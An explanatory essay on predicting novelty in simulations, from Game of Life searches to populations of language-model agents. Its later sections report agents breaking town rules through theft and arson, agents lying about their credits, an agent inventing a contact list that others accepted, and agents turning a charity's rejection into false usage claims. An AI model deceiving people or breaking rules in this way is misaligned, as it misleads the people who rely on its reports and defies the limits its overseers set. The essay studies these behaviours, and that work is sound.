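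Even with independent draws, the estimate can be more useful for ruling out large chances than for measuring tiny ones. According to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the probability that the true chance of something new exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n) for n objects, whatever the frequencies of the kinds. For 10,000 objects and an ε of two percentage points, this bound is about 2%, but that ε is five times the 0.4% in the example. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator can reliably keep its relative error small for every possible set of frequencies.

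Software testers use the same method. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats each distinct behaviour of a program as a species and estimates the chance that the next test input will reveal a new one. If no test has exposed an error, this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one, because an error would be a new species.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) warns that when a testing program uses what it has already found to choose its next inputs, new species can surge suddenly. Evolving and learning populations break the assumption in a similar way, because each new strategy changes what the others have to deal with. In hide-and-seek, roughly 270 million games passed between locking the ramps and box surfing. An estimate based on the strategies seen in the middle of that period would have put the chance of a new one at almost zero.

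Someone also has to decide what counts as a new kind. Catagolue sorts objects by their cells and how they move, so it would list a new still life even if nobody had a use for it. If somebody discovered that a known still life could reflect gliders, Catagolue would not list it as new.

### Can anyone list the possibilities?

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman thinks a lack of imagination does not fully explain the difficulty in biology. With Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, he argued in 2012 that nobody can state beforehand all the functions the parts of organisms might come to serve. A physicist normally starts with a fixed set of variables and asks how their values will change. In evolution, new functions keep appearing, and a biologist then needs new variables to describe what matters for survival. One of his examples is a screwdriver, which can open a tin, wedge a door or do any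 number of other things, and no rule can list them all.

Feathers are a biological example. Lehman and colleagues mention a leading theory that feathers first evolved in dinosaurs to control temperature and only later served for flight. Listing every future use of a feather would have required foreseeing which animals would have feathers and what surroundings they would live in.

Kauffman's claim can't hold for the states of a finite automaton, because we can list all of them. Wolfram listed every way to fill a three-by-three square in Life. There are 512, or 102 if rotations and reflections count as the same. Of the 102, 79 end up completely static and 17 end up repeating every two steps. The glider fits in a three-by-three square, so it was one of the 102 patterns that Conway's group could have tried by hand.

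Kauffman's side can reasonably reply that listing states is not the same as recognizing useful structures. Someone with all 102 patterns would still have to think to check whether any of them reappeared elsewhere. For example, people had seen the conduit of 1972 work without recognizing it.

A defender of listing could answer that we can list the tests too. A yes-or-no property of the 512 fillings is defined by which of them have it, so there are exactly 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, such properties. One of them is "moves without changing shape". But almost all the others are arbitrary collections that nobody would want, and the list doesn't show which ones will matter, because that depends on what people later try to build. For finite automata, then, Kauffman is wrong if he means that nobody can write the possibilities down, but right that writing them down doesn't identify the important ones.

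On an infinite board, even a precisely described structure can be hard to find. In *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025) argue that no general method can determine whether promising rules will produce a particular form of complexity, and that people would have to come across an example or search nearly everything. This claim goes further than the halting argument, and they offer it as a philosophical argument rather than a theorem.

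Their own model let them calculate how often something outside their list of objects would appear, without describing it. They let Life settle, flipped one random cell, let it settle again and repeated the process. On an infinite board, they followed only the nine most common objects and put more complicated results into a single category called "bang". In their first version, when an object that has lasted a long time finally leaves the list, it vanishes about 36% of the time and turns into a "bang" about 64%.

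They also defined a structure before anyone had an example. The patterns in an "immortal" set would turn only into one another, whichever cell was flipped. On boards up to ten cells wide with joined edges, they followed everything that could develop from a block and found no immortal set except the empty board.

### Searching for simulations by their appearance

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, tried to automate the step of recognizing that a simulation has produced something interesting. Their method, ASAL, relies mainly on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the internet. CLIP turns each picture or phrase into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to pictures and phrases that match. ASAL runs a simulation, turns pictures of it into these lists, and changes the simulation's rules or starting state to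 improve a score calculated from them.

If a researcher has a target in mind, the score measures how well the pictures match a phrase describing it. Kumar and colleagues asked for "a caterpillar" in Particle Life, where coloured particles attract and repel one another, and found one only when the simulation had at least 1,000 particles. They also asked for "one cell" followed by "two cells" in an automaton whose rule is a neural network, and the search found a rule under which a cell-like shape copies itself. When a search failed, they usually blamed the limits of the simulation, but the search could also have missed a structure that was possible.

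ASAL can also look for continuing novelty without a named target. It compares the picture at each time T with every earlier picture and keeps the closest match:

```
score  =  average over T of  (greatest similarity between the picture at T
                              and any earlier picture)
```

A low score means the simulation keeps producing pictures unlike its earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues calculated this score for all 262,144 rules in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and its number of live neighbours. Conway's Life came in the top 5%. This is some evidence that the score picks out rules people find interesting, but Life is only one example, and the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules.

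A third kind of search looks for a collection of simulations that differ as much as possible from one another. In Lenia, a version of Life with continuous space and time, it found many previously unseen forms that look like cells and bacteria seen under a microscope. In Boids, a model of flocking, it rediscovered flocks and also found groups that snaked or circled. The collections were less interesting, as judged by eye, when the search compared raw pixels instead of CLIP's lists of numbers.

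These results would have been hard to get by studying the rules. When Kumar and colleagues gradually changed the settings of one Boids simulation into those of another, the simulations in between looked disordered and resembled neither. Knowing the behavior at two settings therefore helped little in predicting the behavior between them.

With ASAL, a person no longer has to watch every run, but it measures novelty only by appearance. The Snark, a stable glider reflector, looks like any other still life until a glider hits it. A search that compared pictures of undisturbed patterns would probably miss it, much as players overlooked the 1972 conduit.

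Searching for a target also requires somebody to name it. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a second model, Gemma-3, for this. Gemma-3 proposes a target in words, ASAL searches Lenia for a match, and the process repeats with a new target. A person therefore doesn't have to think of each target, but the method can still search only for targets that Gemma-3 can describe.

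## Populations of language-model agents

Language models can be tools for searching a simulation, as Gemma-3 was, but they can also be the agents in it. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers turn one into an agent by giving it a written description of a situation and a record of what has happened to that agent so far, then treating its reply as the agent's move. The program normally picks each word at random, using probabilities the network supplies, so the same prompt can lead to different moves.

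### A rule that nobody can look up

Schelling's rule for moving house fits in a sentence, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. Whoever runs the simulation can apply the agents' rule, but to find out what an agent tends to do in a given situation, they have to present that situation many times and count the replies. Even small experiments have too many situations to test this way. If an agent remembers five rounds of a game in which it and its partner each chose one of two names, it can have 4⁵ = 1,024 different memories. With ten names, it can have 100⁵, or ten billion.

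Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. If ten agents each had an independent 50% chance of failing at a task, all ten would fail about once in a thousand trials. But when the cause of a failure lies in the model they share, all ten may well fail together.

Replacing the model changes the rule that every agent follows, so a threshold measured on one model may not hold for the next. Companies also retire old models, after which nobody can exactly repeat the experiments that used them, though anyone can still run a cellular automaton pattern such as the R-pentomino.

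### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ, but nothing rewards agreement across the whole population. An agent's prompt contains its last five rounds and its score, but doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a larger group.

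The experiments tested four models, usually in populations of 24 agents that all used the same model. One letter became dominant each time. Populations using three of the models reached agreement by round 15, while those using the least advanced model, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents converged at a similar speed, and populations that could choose from all 26 letters also converged.

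In the standard mathematical version of this game, every name is equally likely to win, and chance decides which one does. The language models favoured some letters over others, and the favourites differed between models. Sometimes the agents' initial preferences explained this. When the list included the whole alphabet, most agents started with A, and the population always settled on A. With a ten-letter list that left out A, individual agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama-2-70b-Chat showed no detectable preference in their first round, but their populations still favoured certain letters.

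#### Where the collective bias comes from

To trace this bias, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. With no memory of earlier rounds, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, consistent with an even chance. After one round, an agent nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. The overall split was still close to even at that point, and a clear preference appeared in the third round.

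If the model treated the two letters alike, swapping Q and M throughout an agent's memory would simply swap its choice. The last two columns below would then be equal:

| The agent's first two rounds | Chance that it picks M next | Chance that it picks Q next if the letters are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Played Q against M, then M against Q | 54.9% | 15.2% |
| Played Q against M, then M against M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
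| Played Q against Q, then Q against M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played M against M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

M does better in every row, and its advantage is by far the largest in the first, where the agent has failed twice and has no successful letter to return to. The four memories and their swapped versions are about equally common at this stage, and averaging over all eight gives M a 56.3% share. Agents then meet M more often, which makes M more likely to succeed, and its lead grows until every agent uses M.

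The first-round test can't rule out a tiny initial preference, since 10,000 trials have a margin of error of about one percentage point. But the average in the second round leaned slightly towards Q, at 51.3%, so the differences in the table explain the result better. The bias also appeared with other prompts, with random strings in place of letters, and in a version of the model without the extra training that makes it follow instructions.

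Ashery and colleagues say that this bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents, which is true if the test covers only an agent's first choice. However, the table comes from asking single agents what they would do with a given memory. It provides the data about the rule that a first-choice test lacks, so a forecaster could have used it to pick M as the likely winner before running any population.

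#### How many agents it takes to change the name

The researchers then filled every agent's memory with one letter and added committed agents that always played the other. When there were enough committed agents, the whole population switched to their letter.

The share of committed agents needed to replace the established letter ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% with Llama-2-70b-Chat. It was higher when the established letter was the stronger one, meaning the one that tended to win from a fresh start. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that began on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one with no committed agents.

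An earlier experiment with people pointed to a threshold of about 25%. For language models, that figure would have been too high by a factor of twelve in one case and too low by a factor of nearly three in another. The difference between the models may be somewhat smaller than these numbers, because the 2% figure comes from populations of 48 agents that remembered only three rounds, and a shorter memory probably makes a convention easier to overturn.

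### The same game with people

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, had already run the game with volunteers recruited online. Each pair saw a picture of a face and tried to give it the same name, gaining 50 cents if they succeeded and losing 25 cents if they failed. Players didn't know who their partners were or how many others were taking part.

The researchers varied who could meet whom. In some groups of 24, each person played only with the same four others, who were neighbours on a ring or people chosen at random. Several competing names emerged in these groups, and on average a third of the players used the most popular one. In the other groups, anyone could meet anyone. Players were slower to succeed at first because they rarely met the same partner again, but the whole group agreed on one name between rounds 20 and 22. Groups of 48 and 96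 people in which anyone could meet anyone also agreed on one name.

The two experiments answer different parts of the five forecasting questions:

| Question | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Can a shared name form without a coordinator? | Yes | Yes |
| Will it? | Yes if everyone can meet, but not within about 30 rounds if each person has four fixed partners | Yes if everyone can meet; other networks not tested |
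| How often does each name win? | Not measured | Unevenly, based on 20 to 40 runs per model |
| When? | Rounds 20 to 22 in groups of 24 | By round 15 for three of the four models |
| Which agent starts the winning name? | Not tested | Not tested |

Players in most of the human groups made up their own names, so the experiment can't show whether people have a collective bias like the models'. To find out, researchers would have to give many groups the same short list and count how many groups settle on each name.

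### Five simulated towns

The naming game allows one kind of move. The company Emergence AI gave its agents more than 120, including voting, writing blog posts, stealing and setting fire to buildings. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, planned to run for 15 days. The agents had roles such as scientist or conflict mediator and had to earn energy to stay alive. All five towns had the same roles, starting conditions and rules, which banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Only the language model differed:

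| Model | Survivors out of ten | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |

The agents in the GPT-5-mini town seem to have failed in the same way, since they did little harm but neglected the actions they needed to survive.

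#### Whether the model or luck made the difference

Emergence AI says it ran each town "several times" and the broad outcome was consistent, though the numbers varied. But it reports figures from only one representative run per town. The company's paper (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*) says the same and doesn't give the number of runs.

The number of towns run with each model matters because the ten agents in a town influence one another, so each town counts as one trial, not ten. If one Claude town survives and one Grok town dies out, luck could easily be the reason. Suppose instead that there are three towns of each kind, and only the Claude towns survive. If the model made no difference, the chance that the three survivors would all be Claude towns is 1 in 20. With five towns of each kind, the chance of the same pattern would be 1 in 252. A handful of repeats could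 settle whether the model affects survival, and the company may already have enough. But readers need the outcome of every run to check this, and Akkil and colleagues present the results as illustrations, not as causal claims or a ranking of models.

#### The mixed town

An agent's behaviour may depend on its neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but the two in the mixed town committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. Emergence AI concludes that safe agents can pick up bad habits from others.

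The evidence for this is weak. If the agents in the all-Claude town were about as active as those two, the same crime rate would have produced around 15 crimes there, so the difference is unlikely to be chance if the crimes were independent events. But one agent committed all three crimes in a single run, so one bad turn in its history could account for them.

Knowing which model each agent runs on isn't enough to predict which agents will commit the crimes, either. The mixed town had three Gemini agents, and the paper's breakdown attributes 114 crimes to one, 102 to another and 3 to the last. (The breakdown totals 237 crimes across all agents, not 352, so the company apparently counted differently in its two accounts.) A forecaster could reasonably have expected the worst offender to be a Gemini agent, but not which one it would be.

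Crime in this town rose steeply and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the agents may have begun to restrain one another. According to the company's account, seven of the ten agents died, which could explain much of the levelling off even if the agents developed no new norm.

#### What the crime count leaves out

A forecast that agents in the Claude town would behave well would have been correct about crime but not about honesty. The town had no crime, on figures that cover punches, thefts and arson. But Akkil and colleagues also checked what agents said about their money against the town's accounts. The Claude town had the most proven cases of agents claiming to have no credits when they did, with 18, compared with 3 in the Gemini town.

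The paper also reports that the towns diverged within the first week, and suggests that early data might be enough to predict the outcome. In two of the five towns, all the agents were dead by then, so the prediction is trivial. For the other three, the idea is promising but still needs testing on new runs.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents based on different companies' models work on open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. AI Digest, a research initiative, started the project with four agents in April 2025. By 2026 there were 27, according to Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

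Some failures involve the whole group. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes how OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people for an event. The other agents accepted that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. These agents ran on different models, so agents can err together because they agree too readily, as well as because they share a model.

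Kozobarich explains how the agents' memory makes such errors last. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its notes, and it shortens them when they get too long. The notes tend to keep a conclusion but lose the doubts about it. In one case, a charity politely rejected a tool the agents had built to check whether people qualify for benefits. The agents recorded this as a sign of interest, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that the charity used the tool to check more than 100 million people.

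Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". It shows that such things can happen, but not how often. The Village has only one copy of each model, with one set of memories, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that copy's history.

The organizers ran one of the goals, a contest to win as many computer games as possible, both with and without a shared chat. With the chat, agents announced which games were going well, and others switched to those games and scored higher. Without it, each agent stuck with the first game it had tried. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of communication than anecdotes from the main run.

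Another repeated experiment shows how hard it is to forecast a group's results from its members' abilities. In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. A year later, much more capable agents raised $510, as Tekofsky reports in *More capable AI, less money raised*. But people could no longer join the chat, and fewer were following along, so we can't tell from the two totals how the newer models affected the result. Researchers can now use more than a year of the agents' records, according to Binksmith in *How the AI Village works*, so they could look for a pattern in the earlier months and test it on the later ones.

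### Social networks of agents

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, has much larger populations. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that a hierarchy formed quickly, with attention concentrated on a few accounts. The accounts that commented most were mostly different from those that received the most comments. Only about 1% of the links between commenters and posters went both ways. The figure may be higher in reality, because the data include who commented on whose post but not every exchange within the comments.

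Norms also seem to form. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they converged on the norms of particular communities, enforced these norms and responded strongly to social rewards.

Findings about the site's tone are harder to reconcile. *Form Without Function* (2026) summarizes one study of 39,026 posts that found toxic responses were rare, and another of 19,802 posts that found widespread hostility to humans and coordinated networks of bots. Both could be right, since a post can be hostile to humans without any agent replying rudely to another.

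It is also unclear whether interaction on the site caused these patterns. *Let There Be Claws* suggests that agents may reproduce a hierarchy by default, because language models learn from text in which people defer to popular accounts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) sets a stricter test, counting only changes in an agent's behaviour that come from sustained interaction with other agents, not from outside events or from drift that would have happened anyway. The most direct way to apply this test would be to compare the agents with copies kept off the site, as the Village's organizers did with the games.

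Even then, researchers can observe only one run of Moltbook. Salganik and colleagues needed eight copies of their music market to find out which features of a hit were predictable. A study of one network can show that a hierarchy formed, but not whether the same accounts would rank highest in a second run.

Smaller projects have also reported roles and written rules. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) describes a four-week experiment in California in which 239 people's agents arranged introductions for their owners and, without being asked, drafted their own charter. It also covers Project Sid, in which 30 agents in the game Minecraft took up 15 occupations. This division of labour depended on the agents having a common goal and being able to observe one another. These conditions are more useful to a forecaster than the number of occupations because they indicate when to expect specialists.

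### Evidence that would support a forecast

Repeated runs are the most basic requirement. Huxiu reports on a review of 576 simulations with language models in which some group behaviours disappeared or reversed when researchers ran the simulations again. A few repeats can show that two models differ, but a reliable forecast for one model requires more of them. If all five towns survive in five runs, the chance of a town dying out could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate all five would survive about one time in 20. If all 20 survived in 20 runs, that limit would fall to 14%.

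Researchers should also write down their predictions before the runs, because a town produces so many events that somebody can always find an early sign of the outcome afterwards. On day 12, one of the Claude agents in the mixed town published its own statistical analysis of the other agents' behaviour, with four predictions and a probability for each, so that someone could score them later.

Finally, the forecast has to hold for a model that was not used to produce it. The forecast that a fully mixed group will settle on one name has passed this test, since it held for people and then for four language models. Forecasts of how large a minority is needed to overturn that name have not passed it.

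The collective bias in the naming game would be a good candidate for a full test. Researchers could take a new model and ten pairs of names, choosing pairs in which the model initially prefers neither name. They would measure its choices after each of the eight two-round histories, record a prediction of which name will win in each pair, and then run many populations. Coin tosses would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of predicting all ten winners correctly.

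Prompt design also matters. In the review of 576 simulations, models could identify the purpose of the study about 65% of the time, and about half of the prompts contained instructions that restricted the agents' behaviour. An agent may produce the expected result because it recognizes the experiment, and a new model's training text may include the results published for the older model. Random strings are therefore better names than Q and M.
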